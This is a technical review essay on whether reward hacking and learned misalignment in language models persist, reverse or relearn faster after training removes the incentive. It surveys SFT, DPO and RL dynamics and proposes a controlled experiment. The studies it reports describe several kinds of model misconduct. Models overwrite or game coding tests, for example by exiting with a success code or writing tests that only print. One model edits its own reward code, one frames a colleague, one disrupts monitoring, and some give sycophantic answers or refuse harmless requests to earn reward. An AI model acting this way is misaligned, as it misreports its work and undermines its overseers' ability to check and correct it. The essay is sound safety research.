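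SFT works quickly only when it trains a model on answers the model rarely gives. Training on hacks takes about 1,005 units to raise the hacking rate from 50% to 99.9%, and training on honest answers reverses that in 7.9 units. A model that SFT has taught to hack almost every time is therefore quick to repair with SFT but slow to repair with RL. An experiment that taught the behaviour with one method and removed it with the other would measure the difference between the methods as well as the persistence of the behaviour.

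When there is a third possible answer, even exact policy gradient can move a model toward an inferior one for a while. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two models that both start with 94% of their probability on one poor answer. The first gives 5% to the best answer and 1% to another inferior one, and is nearly optimal after 100 iterations. The second has those two shares swapped. It moves to the other inferior answer and needs more than 7,000 iterations to leave it. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) adds that the best answer's probability can fall during that time. In a repair, the inferior answer that delays the model is likely to be a subtler hack that gets almost as much reward as honest work. The model does eventually leave it, though very slowly, so the hack is not a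 second stable state.

### How the DPO loss can fall while the answers stay the same

DPO has no trouble finding honest answers, because its training pairs contain them. Its difficulty is that the loss measures change from the reference and not what the model now prefers. For one pair, the loss is

−ln σ(βm), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and the margin m is how far training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. At the start m is zero and the loss is 0.693, however strongly the model favours the hack.

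Suppose the reference is a corrupted checkpoint that hacks 99.9% of the time, and β is 0.5. The size of the push on m is β·σ(−βm), so it weakens as the margin grows:

| Margin m | Loss | Hacking rate | Push, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.313 | 99.3% | 54% |
| 4 | 0.127 | 94.8% | 24% |
| 6.9 | 0.031 | 50% | 6% |

After the loss has fallen 82%, the model still hacks on 95% of tries. If users always get its most probable answer, they see no change.

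Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove the general rule that if the reference model favours the rejected answer by log-odds c, the trained model comes to favour the preferred answer only when the loss falls to −ln σ(βc). They also trained three models on a standard set of human preferences. When the 2.8-billion-weight model reached its lowest loss on held-out data, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Developers usually stop at about that point because further training overfits.

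When the push becomes too weak to matter depends on the run. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, treats training as over once the push drops below a tolerance τ, which gives a final margin of (1/β)·ln(β/τ − 1). With β = 1 and τ = 0.01, the margin stops at 4.6, and the model in the table would still hack 91% of the time. With β at or below 2τ, the model would not move at all. Kruzhilov's own runs had a tolerance nearer 0.0006, which allows much larger margins at ordinary values of β, so saturation is not inevitable. Some of those runs had nearly identical loss curves but moved very different distances from the reference model.

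*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that when the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough, the best policy under a KL penalty still prefers that answer, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin for the chosen answer grows, without limit. DPO therefore has the better target in this case, but it can still fail because its updates weaken as training moves toward that target.

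A worse failure is possible when the model can word the same hack in many ways. Suppose it gives the honest answer 0.1% of the time, wording A of the hack 50% and wording B 49.9%, and the training pair contains only the honest answer and wording A. DPO can reach a margin of 10 by suppressing A alone. At β = 0.5 the loss is then below 0.01, but A's probability has moved to B and the model still hacks 99.8% of the time. This example is invented, but *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that DPO can similarly shift probability from preferred answers to answers with the opposite meaning, and that training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it less safe as a result.

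### Where two stable states could come from

None of this is bistability, which requires hacking to make further hacking more rewarding or spread faster. In Noy-Meir's picture, a model whose groups are all uniform is like a ball on a flat shelf rather than in a hollow, because the reward does not push it away from its current behaviour and would not pull it back if something else moved it.

Aphale and Liu propose one such loop, in which a model whose answers are too alike produces uniform groups, gets little gradient, and loses more of its variety. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model for between 1 and 5.8 passes over the same data, then trained every version with identical GRPO. Longer fine-tuning raised the share of problems solved at the first try from 15% to 19%, but it lowered the best ten-try score after GRPO from 0.81 to 0.48. At the worst point, 85% of the most heavily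 fine-tuned model's groups were uniform. A second model, which started well above the 0.083 threshold, did not collapse.

This shows that training history can determine how well later RL works, but it is weaker evidence for a second stable state, because the collapsed model partly recovered in the last 200 steps. Neither a KL penalty nor a change to the fine-tuning rescued it, though Aphale and Liu tried each at only one setting. They connect the collapse to loss of plasticity, the tendency of networks to learn less readily after long training. Loss of plasticity alone would slow learning in both directions, so a repair would take more training, but this would not create a second stable state.

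Another candidate follows from the policy-gradient rule itself. Suppose the corrected grader still gives hacks and honest answers the same reward, and some of the model's answers fail outright. Each successful kind of answer gains score in proportion to how often the model gives it, so the gap in log-odds between hack and honest answer grows at the rate

(share that fail) × (share that hack − share that are honest)

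When hacking and honest behaviour earn equal reward, training makes the more common one even more common. Rad and colleagues prove the same winner-take-all result for GRPO. Two models with the same reward can therefore end at opposite extremes, one hacking and one honest, depending on which behaviour was more common in each at the start. This requires the two behaviours' rewards to be exactly equal. Under the exact rule, a behaviour with any lasting reward advantage eventually takes over, and a KL penalty restores the single resting point.

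A loop with two separate thresholds could arise if a model loses honest skill when it stops practising. This is an argument, not a finding. Suppose honest attempts succeed 80% of the time in a model that never hacks and 20% in one that always does, with a straight line between. If a success earns 1 and a hack earns h, hacking pays better whenever

h > 0.8 − 0.6p

An honest model starts hacking when h rises above 0.8, but a hacking model stops only when h falls below 0.2. At h = 0.5 both states are stable, with the boundary between them at p = 0.5. SFT on honest answers would therefore only need to bring hacking below half, and ordinary RL would then move the model the rest of the way to the honest state. Cutting h to zero would also work as long as some honest skill survived. If none did, honest attempts would earn nothing either, so RL would not push the model back towards honesty.

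It is uncertain whether skill decays like this. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, found that training a model on several objectives at once often improves some and worsens others. By their rule, an objective improves when its reward rises and falls with the total score. Honest skill could therefore decline if hacking earns the score at its expense, but to a first approximation it would not decline from neglect alone. The slow decay that Luo and colleagues found also suggests that a brief period of hacking would leave most of the skill intact.

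The most suggestive measurement comes from *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics problems with a loophole and tested it on problems without one. The model's score on the clean problems peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data, and reached zero after two. The main direction of change in its weights also turned further between steps 20 and 80 than in a run without hacking. A single number such as θ cannot represent this turn, so a model could return to its old hacking rate with quite different weights.

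If the model scored zero on clean problems, honest attempts would earn no reward, as the argument requires. But the model may still have been able to do the mathematics and simply stopped trying. Retraining it on clean problems would help to show whether it had lost the skill or stopped using it. A quick recovery would mean that hacking had hidden the skill, while a recovery as slow as the original learning would mean that the skill was gone.

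## The pull back to earlier behaviour, and the faster relearning that follows

In the two-answer model, nothing pulls a network back towards its earlier behaviour unless its developers add a KL penalty. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that real language models have such a pull even without the penalty, because pretraining uses so much more data than later training. They call this elasticity, and argue that it makes pretrained models resist fine-tuning and fine-tuned models move back towards their pretrained behaviour when trained further. If they are right, misbehaviour learned in fine-tuning should be easy to train out, but misbehaviour learned from the pretraining text should keep returning.

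### The argument from compression

Any model that predicts text can also compress it. If the model gives a token probability p, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for it, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training improves the compression by lowering the average of −log p.

Ji and colleagues treat pretraining and fine-tuning as a single job of compressing several datasets with a limited number of weights. They compare it to a region with one large city and some villages, where the way to get the most output overall is to supply the city first. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the fine-tuning data and D₃ a small later disturbance, and let k be the size of D₁ divided by the size of D₂. As D₃ grows from almost nothing, they derive

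(change in compression of D₂) ≈ constant × k × (change in compression of D₁)

If the pretraining data are a million times larger than the fine-tuning data, the disturbance affects the fine-tuning data about a million times as much as the pretraining data. Similarly, when two springs are joined end to end, the same force stretches the weaker one further.

The derivation assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence, and the pretraining text is no longer in use when the disturbance is introduced. Ji and colleagues also interpret a lower value of the theorem's compression measure as better, although the measure is defined to rise as compression improves. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the disturbance improves the compression of both datasets. The argument works better as an analogy than as a proof, and the evidence for elasticity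 comes from the experiments.

### Experiments on resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models for one pass over a dataset and saved a copy after each third. They then trained earlier copies on answers that later copies had written, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models, three datasets and three pairs of copies. For the first and third copies of Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 when the third copy trained on the first's answers and 0.235 when the first trained on the third's. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Training loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so the differences may have arisen because later copies wrote less predictable answers.

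The rebound experiments are more informative. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Good behaviour meant continuing a film review positively in one task and answering safely in the other. The models trained on the most good examples behaved best before the second phase, worsened fastest during it and ended up worst. The decline levelled off after a while. The initial decline was steeper in larger Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in copies of TinyLlama with more pretraining. In the film-review task, the pattern also appeared when the second phase used DPO and when the bad examples came first.

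Part of this pattern, the steep fall that levels off, can occur without a spring-like restoring force. Under SFT on opposing examples, the rate p in the two-answer model falls at a speed of p²(1 − p), which is 0.147 when the rate is 70% and 0.009 when it is 10%. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes the faster return of deeply aligned models to their greater distance from the pretrained state, which strengthens the restoring force. Distance could explain a faster fall, but it doesn't explain why the models that started highest ended lowest. If they were all returning to the same resting point, they should end at the same rate. Perhaps a model with more practice at film reviews learns faster from new film reviews, whatever their tone.

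### The rebound and driving forces

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong replace the spring analogy with an equation for a single step of SFT. Their alignment score S is the probability that the model's answer belongs to a chosen set. The same mathematics applies whether the set contains safe answers, positive reviews or misaligned advice.

In the simplest version, each answer is one token, and training on an answer directly raises only that answer's score. The change in S is then

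ΔS = η · S(1 − S) · [(a − b)·d − S·Σaᵢ² + (1 − S)·Σbᵢ²]

Here η is the learning rate, a is how the model divides its probability among the answers in the set, b is how it divides the rest among the answers outside it, and d is each answer's share of the training data. The term (a − b)·d is the driving force, which is positive when the data look more like the model's answers inside the set than like those outside it. The other two terms make up the rebound force. The sum Σaᵢ² is 1 if the model always uses the same answer from the set and 0.1 if it uses ten equally often.

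Suppose a model answers dangerous requests safely 80% of the time and otherwise gives one of ten equally likely unsafe answers. Someone then trains it on those ten answers in equal numbers.

| Safe answers | Rebound force | Driving force | Change in S, divided by η |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stock refusal | −0.78 | −0.10 | −0.141 |
| Ten, equally likely | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.026 |

The model with one stock refusal loses its safe behaviour 5.5 times as fast. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowers the score of each current answer in proportion to its probability, so an answer with most of the probability receives most of the reduction.

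Huang and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B with four sets of safe answers to the same harmful requests. The narrowest set repeated one refusal sentence. The second used ten such sentences, the third used varied answers written by another model, and the fourth used those answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on narrower sets started equally safe but lost safety faster when they were then trained on either unsafe answers or general instructions unrelated to safety.

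The rebound force does not act by itself. If a model trains on a fair sample of its own answers, the driving force exactly cancels the rebound force, and S stays the same on average. The simple formula also does not refer to the pretrained model. When the answers inside and outside the set are equally varied, the rebound force is zero at S = 0.5, wherever pretraining left the model. The rebound force is therefore quite different from Ji's spring, although both predict that a strongly shifted model will be easy to shift back.

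In a real network, training on one prompt also changes the answers to others. The kernel measures how much, and the simple equation above assumes an "identity kernel", meaning no such spillover. For the general case, Huang and colleagues assume that the relative pattern of these influences stays about the same throughout fine-tuning. This assumption excludes pretraining, which builds the features the network uses, and any fine-tuning long enough to change them. The theory therefore cannot describe the slow decay of representations that Luo and colleagues observed, or the loss of honest skill that might make a model bistable. The split into two forces also applies only to SFT, because in RL d would depend on the model's own answers and change along with S.

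### Learning, reversing and re-exposing

In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues gave pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B some general instruction training, then applied supervised fine-tuning in three stages. To study misalignment, they trained the models on harmful or incorrect advice, then on correct advice, then on the harmful advice again. Other runs used safe and unsafe answers, or positive and negative film reviews. Each stage used 8,192 examples.

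In the second stage, the models quickly returned to their starting scores, however long the first stage had lasted. A few steps of training on correct advice removed most of the misaligned models' bad behaviour, much as OpenAI had found with a GPT model, so the misalignment was easy to reverse when measured by behaviour alone.

Before starting the third stage, Huang and colleagues searched the second stage for the checkpoint whose score best matched the original score. They tested every 128 steps, then every step within the most promising window. They required a match within 0.5 percentage points for safety and film reviews, but allowed 3 points for misalignment because that test had only 44 prompts. If a model answers each prompt once and its true misalignment rate is 5%, the standard error is about 3 points. Some of the misaligned models may therefore not have fully returned to their starting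 rate.

Starting from these matched checkpoints, models that had originally trained longer on the first behaviour relearned it faster. Huang and colleagues call this the rehearsal priming effect. It appeared in all the tasks, and a few steps of harmful training brought back the full misalignment.

The simple equation shows how two models with the same score can relearn at different speeds. Suppose each gives bad advice 2% of the time and has 100 equally likely good answers. The first model's bad advice is spread evenly over ten kinds. The second model has already been through harmful training and its reversal, and 60% of its bad advice is of the one kind found in the harmful data. The other nine kinds make up the rest. Training on that one kind gives a driving force of 0.1 in the first model and 0.6 in the second. With the rebound force included, bad advice initially increases 5.6 times as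 fast in the second model, even though a tester who read 100 answers from each would expect to find two bad ones in both cases.

Benign training lowers S, but S does not depend on how the model divides the remaining bad answers, so a developer can return S to exactly its old value without restoring the old division.

### A measurable trace

Huang and colleagues did not measure the forces, because the quantities are too large to compute for a full language model. They describe the relearning experiments as a check that the behaviour is consistent with the theory. They did measure a trace of the first stage in Gemma 2 2B, by recording how much probability the model gave to each token of the first-stage data at the matched checkpoints. The table shows the increase over the model before the first stage, calculated from the averages of three runs.

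| First-stage data | Increase after 128 first-stage steps | Increase after 1,024 first-stage steps |
|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 11% | 14% |
| Negative film reviews | 13% | 14% |
| Safe answers | 26% | 40% |
| Misaligned advice | 18% | 20% |

Most of the trace appeared within 128 steps, and training for eight times as long added fairly little. In one of the three misalignment runs, the longest first stage left a smaller trace than the shortest. So a developer who catches a bad incentive early may still have a primed model.

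Some of the increase may come from training on film reviews in general, not from the behaviour. The comparison model had gone through neither training stage, and training on negative reviews probably makes positive ones more predictable too. A better comparison would be a model trained on neutral text of the same kind in the first stage and then put through the same reversal. Without that control, the experiments show that earlier training matters, but not how much of the effect comes from the misbehaviour itself.

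Even so, they distinguish the reversal of behaviour from the reversal of internal state, which a single test of behaviour would not. These models had a residual rate close to zero, and nothing suggests that they had a second stable state. Their behaviour was fully reversible, within the precision of the tests, but their internal state was not. A developer who has kept the bad training data can look for a remaining internal trace without retraining the model, by comparing the probabilities that the model and a suitable control assign to those data.

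### Length as a rival explanation

Differences in style between good and bad training data can make a recovery look faster than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then sound advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 sound examples were enough to realign the model, and further risky training then failed to misalign it. This resistance is the opposite of rehearsal priming, and had it held up, it would have been good news for anyone repairing a model.

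But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, which made the realignment look faster and more durable than it was. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and training on risky answers could misalign the model again.

Huang's safety experiments may have a similar weakness. The safe answers came from Qwen3 8B and the unsafe ones from an existing dataset, so the models may partly have been switching between two writing styles. This objection applies less to the film reviews, because people wrote the reviews used in both phases. Rehearsal priming appeared there too, so a difference in style is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

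### How long the trace lasts

Enough further training can probably erase the trace, just as it eventually made French harder to relearn in the bilingual model of Luo and colleagues. To confirm that random noise in the updates causes this decay, they changed the loss in their grammar experiments so that it stopped pushing down the probability of a dropped rule once it was low enough. The model's use of the dropped rules then stopped falling, but their representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

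Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, could make the trace disappear sooner. Huang and colleagues used no weight decay, and their learning rates were between 0.0000002 and 0.000001, compared with 0.0001 in most of Luo's runs. If Luo's 1/η² rule carried over, weight decay would need 40,000 times as many steps to remove the trace at a learning rate of 0.0000005 as at 0.0001. The models are too different for this to be a reliable estimate, but Huang's settings clearly made a lasting trace more likely.

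Noise is also indiscriminate, so a developer who trained long enough for it to erase a trace of misbehaviour would risk erasing other things the model had learned but was not practising.

Removing the trace directly would require knowing where it is. In the speech models in *Lost but not erased*, the advantage in relearning German depended on the earliest layers, and the gap between these models and the controls was smallest when the researchers removed those layers. Huang and colleagues did not try to locate the trace in their models.

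### Savings and extinction in psychology

Psychologists call the advantage in relearning "savings". Ebbinghaus measured it in *Memory* (1885), with himself as the only subject. He read lists of 16 nonsense syllables between 8 and 64 times, waited 24 hours, then timed how long he took to learn them by heart. Six lists he had not read before took him 1,270 seconds on average. Each reading of the six lists on the first day cut that time by about 12.7 seconds, so three extra readings on the first day saved roughly one reading on the second.

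After 8 or 16 readings, he no longer recognised the lists the next day, but the time he saved in relearning them followed the same rule as for lists he remembered well. By that rule, 16 readings saved about 200 seconds on six lists that felt completely new. So recognition was a poor measure of what he had retained, much as the alignment score is a poor measure of what Huang's models retain.

Ebbinghaus compared the time needed to relearn a list with the time needed to learn a similar but new one. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that researchers who study savings in neural networks use different baselines. They compare relearning with the model's own earlier learning, with its learning of alternative associations, or with learning by a model that never saw the material.

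Ebbinghaus forgot his lists as time passed, but the models were trained against their earlier behaviour. Extinction in animals is a closer comparison. A rat learns to fear a tone that is followed by a shock, then hears the tone repeatedly without the shock until it stops reacting. The reaction can return after a delay, after the shock alone, or when the rat goes back to the place where it learned the fear. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers therefore widely accept that extinction doesn't erase the association, contrary to the prediction of the influential Rescorla–Wagner model. Mark Bouton proposes that extinction instead creates a second memory, which competes with the first.

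In spontaneous recovery, an extinguished behaviour returns after a delay without any further training. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes rats that spent up to 14 days in their home cages after extinction, and the longer they waited, the more fear they showed. This has no counterpart in a stored AI model, because its weights stay fixed.

Rehearsal priming is more like rapid reacquisition. *Reward-enhanced encoding improves relearning of forgotten associations* distinguishes rapid reacquisition from renewal, in which a response returns in its original setting without needing the original reward or shock. For a model, the equivalent of renewal would be misbehaviour that returned without new training when a prompt resembled the bad training.

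*Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) describes another way an extinguished behaviour can return, called resurgence, which happens when the behaviour that replaced it is rewarded less. A model that had replaced hacking with honest work might start hacking again if its tasks became too hard to solve honestly. SFT experiments cannot test this, because SFT rewards neither behaviour.

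## Experiments that raise an incentive and then remove it

Huang, Chen and Dong reversed their models' behaviour by changing the example answers. To test an incentive, an experimenter would instead let the model write its own answers, reward a behaviour until the model adopts it, then stop the reward and continue training. Few published experiments do even part of this. As of December 2026, none appears to have opened a loophole in an RL reward, closed it and opened it again while tracking how often the model hacks.

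### Two routes to the same DPO setting

In January 2026, Marco Pollanen's *The Viscosity of Logic* compared two routes to the same DPO setting, β = 0.01. Mistral-7B trained for 200 steps at 0.01 on the short route, and for 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01 on the long route. Pollanen ran each route with five random seeds and scored the models on short test questions, called probes. The score, or margin, is the log-probability of a correct answer minus that of an incorrect one, adjusted for length.

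| Probes | Short route | Long route | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (3 questions) | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format (4 questions) | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims, a test of sycophancy (2 questions) | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The long route did worse on all three, and Pollanen advises developers against starting at a high β and lowering it. The statistical support for that advice is weak. With three tests, the usual correction for multiple comparisons requires p to be below 0.017, and none of the results meets that threshold. A rank test on the logic scores gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs.

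There are also very few probes. In Pollanen's main run at β = 0.01, the three logic questions scored −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62, so their average was near zero despite one clear success and two clear failures. The same run scored +1.25 on the sycophancy questions, two points above the five-seed average for the short route. Runs of a single route can therefore differ by twice as much as the two routes do.

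A bigger problem is that the long route had twice as many training steps. The experiment lacks a control trained for 400 steps at β = 0.01. If that model also scored about −0.12 on logic, extra training alone would explain the loss. If it stayed near +0.29, the time at 0.02 would have had a lasting effect.

It is unclear which route applied more pressure. Pollanen treats a larger β as a stronger push towards the preferred answers, whereas on the usual reading it holds the model closer to the reference. The DPO loss partly supports both readings. Its push on the margin m, β·σ(−βm), equals β/2 at the start, so doubling β doubles the initial push. But a larger β also makes the push fade at a smaller margin. The push falls to a tenth of its starting strength at a margin of 147 when β is 0.02, compared with 294 when β is 0.01. Pollanen's optimiser, AdamW, also rescales its updates, which cancels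 much of the initial difference. On the usual reading, the long route held the model closer to the reference for 200 steps and then released it for another 200, so further drift would be unsurprising.

The preference data stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not remove an incentive. It tests whether a model recovers from the effects of a training setting, which is relevant to learned misbehaviour only by analogy.

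### Stopping the reward for a model that already hacks

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closer to this kind of experiment in *IR³*. They started with models that had learned to exploit a flawed reward, and compared each model's answers before and after RL to estimate which features earned undeserved reward. They then continued training in several ways. One removed the incentive by no longer rewarding the suspect features, and another added an opposing incentive by penalizing them.

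| Measure | Hacked model | Features earn nothing | Features cost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward minus true reward | 1.86 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| True reward | 3.52 | 4.21 | 4.38 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 23.4% | 10.8% | 8.2% |

The refusals come from a separate test, in which the model had learned to earn reward by being too cautious. Removing the incentive closed two-thirds of the gap between proxy and true reward, and the penalty closed 78% of it. So a good deal of reward hacking reverses when it is no longer rewarded, and an opposing incentive reverses somewhat more.

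It is unclear how much of the remaining gap of 0.62 is left over from past hacking. Beigi and colleagues used the hacked model as the reference for their KL penalty, which pulls the repaired model back towards hacking. Their list of suspect features may also have been incomplete, which would have left some of the incentive in place. And they did not train a model on the cleaned reward from the beginning for comparison. Such a model might have a gap too, because a proxy rarely matches the true reward exactly.

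In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward tampering, a form of misbehaviour that their training had never directly rewarded. They taught a model to cheat in other ways, from political flattery to altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete, but no training task let it edit its own reward code. General harmlessness training made no significant difference to how often the model tampered with that code.

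Training against flattery cut the tampering substantially, but the rate stayed significantly above that of a model that had never been trained on the cheats. That model did not tamper in any of 100,000 trials, so its true rate is below about 0.003% with 95% confidence. Even if the retraining had cut the original rate of 0.14% by 90%, the retrained model's rate would still have been more than four times that limit.

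This looks like hysteresis, but the retraining addressed only flattery, the mildest of the cheats. Cheating on checklists is much closer to tampering, and the retraining may have left it intact. A fair test would retrain the model on every stage and then check for tampering.

### Closing loopholes one at a time

Developers who discover a hack usually patch it and continue training. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, made this process part of RL training. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote plans for 72 simulated situations governed by rules, such as financial regulations, and received reward for good outcomes. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the software wrote a patch, added it to the prompt, and gave no reward to later plans that violated the patch.

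The model kept finding other loopholes. In 32 situations based on real regulations, it rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that lawmakers later closed, without being prompted to look for any. Patching a hack removes only the incentive for that hack, so the model still has an incentive to find another. Liu and colleagues measured which loopholes the model found, not how quickly it gave up on a closed one, so their results are more about moving to new loopholes than about abandoning old ones.

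IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments, presented at a conference in July 2026, in which models that had learned one exploit generally discovered others faster. Past hacking may therefore leave a model quicker to find the next flaw in its reward even after developers patch the first, which would be a worrying form of history dependence.

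But RL can make a model learn faster whether or not it has taught the model to cheat. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models learned later tasks faster after training on rewards that depended on their answers, but not after training on rewards that didn't. So if a model finds a second exploit faster than a comparison model, this is evidence of a lasting tendency to cheat only if the comparison model has had as much RL, with a reward that did not encourage cheating.

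### Hacking that comes and goes while the loophole stays open

If hacking declines after a loophole closes, the closure may not be the cause. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute report that hacking disappeared and returned while the loophole stayed open. They were trying to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic result in which a model learned to hack coding tests and then misbehaved in unrelated situations.

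Four open models, with 7 to 120 billion weights, trained on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes. One loophole let the model end the program with a success code before any test could run. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In another, the prompt didn't mention the loopholes, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents describing them.

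When the prompt described how to hack, all four models learned to do so at most strengths of KL penalty. With the documents alone, the two Olmo models learned to hack but the two GPT-OSS models did not. Wider misalignment was less consistent. One Olmo 7B model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test, but tried to disrupt monitoring in only 4% on another. Its control, which had the same training with the hacks disabled, also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so comparing the model before and after training would overstate how much of the change came from hacking.

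In several long runs, a model learned to hack, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and further training brought the hacking back "more robustly". The clearest case was an Olmo 32B model. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation but suspect that it may be a quirk of RL. The collapse was probably a general breakdown rather than a return to honest work, because a model that passes no tests is neither hacking successfully nor solving the problems. The runs show that a test of reversal needs a control group whose loophole stays open. Otherwise, an experimenter could mistake such a collapse for a successful repair.

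*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) shows a clearer cause for the drop in hacking. Two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, could rewrite the code that tested their answers. For about ten training steps they often tried to hack this way, but the tests they wrote still checked the answers, and their own code failed those tests. They switched to solving the problems honestly until about step 25, when they found that a test that only prints a message always passes. Hacking soon became their main approach. Both models followed this sequence in all five seeds.

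RL can reduce hacking attempts within ten or fifteen steps when they earn no reward. But those early attempts had rarely been rewarded, and a model that has been rewarded for thousands of hacks might take much longer to stop.

Wu and Tang also showed why hacking returned. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly, though Llama still went back to hacking. They then capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update, and hacking returned sooner as they lowered the cap from 50 to 10. This resembles resurgence in animals. It means that repairing a model requires training problems easy enough for honest work to earn some reward.

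### The same reward after different histories

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the ecologists' test of whether systems with different starting states converge. It uses a number puzzle in which the model is asked to combine given numbers to reach a target, but can also edit the puzzle or the test that checks its answer. The reward depends only on passing the test.

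Khalifa and colleagues collected 15,599 example answers from another model, o4-mini, which had cheated in fewer than 200 of them (about 1.2%). After SFT on these examples, RL led Qwen2.5 7B to hack on more than 96% of problems. When they removed the cheating examples and repeated the same RL, hacking stayed near zero and the model learned to solve about 78% of the problems.

This is the best evidence so far that a model's history can determine whether it hacks under a given reward. It is weaker evidence for bistability, because hacking would have earned more reward even for the honest model. Overriding the test works every time, while honest attempts succeeded only 78% of the time. The honest model probably stayed honest because it almost never tried to cheat. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports the same limit in small models trained on puzzle games, where RL failed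 to discover a useful action that was rare in the training data and made it rarer still. If a model is honest only for this reason, a handful of successful hacks could be enough to make it start hacking.

A second experiment gave mixed results. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples each, with cheating in 5%, 10% or 20% of them. All the versions of Llama 3.2 3B ended up hacking at a rate of about 80%, so the share of cheating examples affected only how soon they reached that rate. For Qwen2.5 3B, the 5% version levelled off at about 19%, while the others reached roughly 45–52%. It is unclear whether a longer run would have closed that gap.

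Khalifa's team also tried reducing the reward for hacking. A hack earned between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the run, while a correct answer earned 1. Hacking fell below 20% and honest performance kept improving. But the team reduced the reward from the first step of RL, before hacking had taken over. To test reversal, they would have had to let hacking reach 96% and then reduce its reward.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

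A proper test could use existing training environments. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* provides two open environments in which Qwen3 4B learns to misbehave, one where it can overwrite coding tests and one where it is partly rewarded for sycophancy in medical conversations. An experimenter could put four groups of models through three phases in each environment.

| Group | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
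|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Hacks pay | Hacks earn nothing | Hacks pay |
| Penalty | Hacks pay | Hacks cost reward | Hacks pay |
| Never hacked | Hacks earn nothing | Hacks earn nothing | Hacks pay |
| Always open | Hacks pay | Hacks pay | Hacks pay |

Phase 2 has to last until the hacking rates level off. The residual rate is then the difference in hacking rate between the reversal group and the group that never hacked. If hacking also falls in the group whose loophole stayed open, closing the loophole can't explain all of the decline in the reversal group.

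Phase 3 measures relearning, and a simple way to compare groups is to count the steps until half of a model's answers are hacks. The group that never hacked has had the same amount of RL, so any general improvement in learning would show up in that group too.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) shows how much such a control can matter. After training models to ignore misleading cues in prompts, the experimenters fine-tuned them for 125 steps on harmless data. Cue following rose again, reversing 19% to 45% of the improvement in the Gemma models. But the same fine-tuning also raised cue following in the original model. Once the experimenters subtracted that rise, the apparent relapse in the Gemma models was within noise of zero.

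Several details could spoil the result. Every group needs the same KL reference, from before phase 1, or no KL penalty at all. The experimenter should close the loophole when hacking reaches 60% in some runs and 99% in others, because a model that almost always hacks may produce too few honest answers for RL to reinforce. The experimenter should also count hacks by checking the code rather than the model's reasoning, because models with a KL penalty in the Institute's runs often reasoned as if they were solving the problem and then hacked anyway.

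Each group would need at least six seeds, since a rank test on six pairs can reach p = 0.03. That makes 72 training phases per environment. Beigi and colleagues put their RL repairs at 20 to 50 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion weights. If each phase took as long, the experiment would need 1,440 to 3,600 GPU-hours per environment, which many university laboratories could provide.

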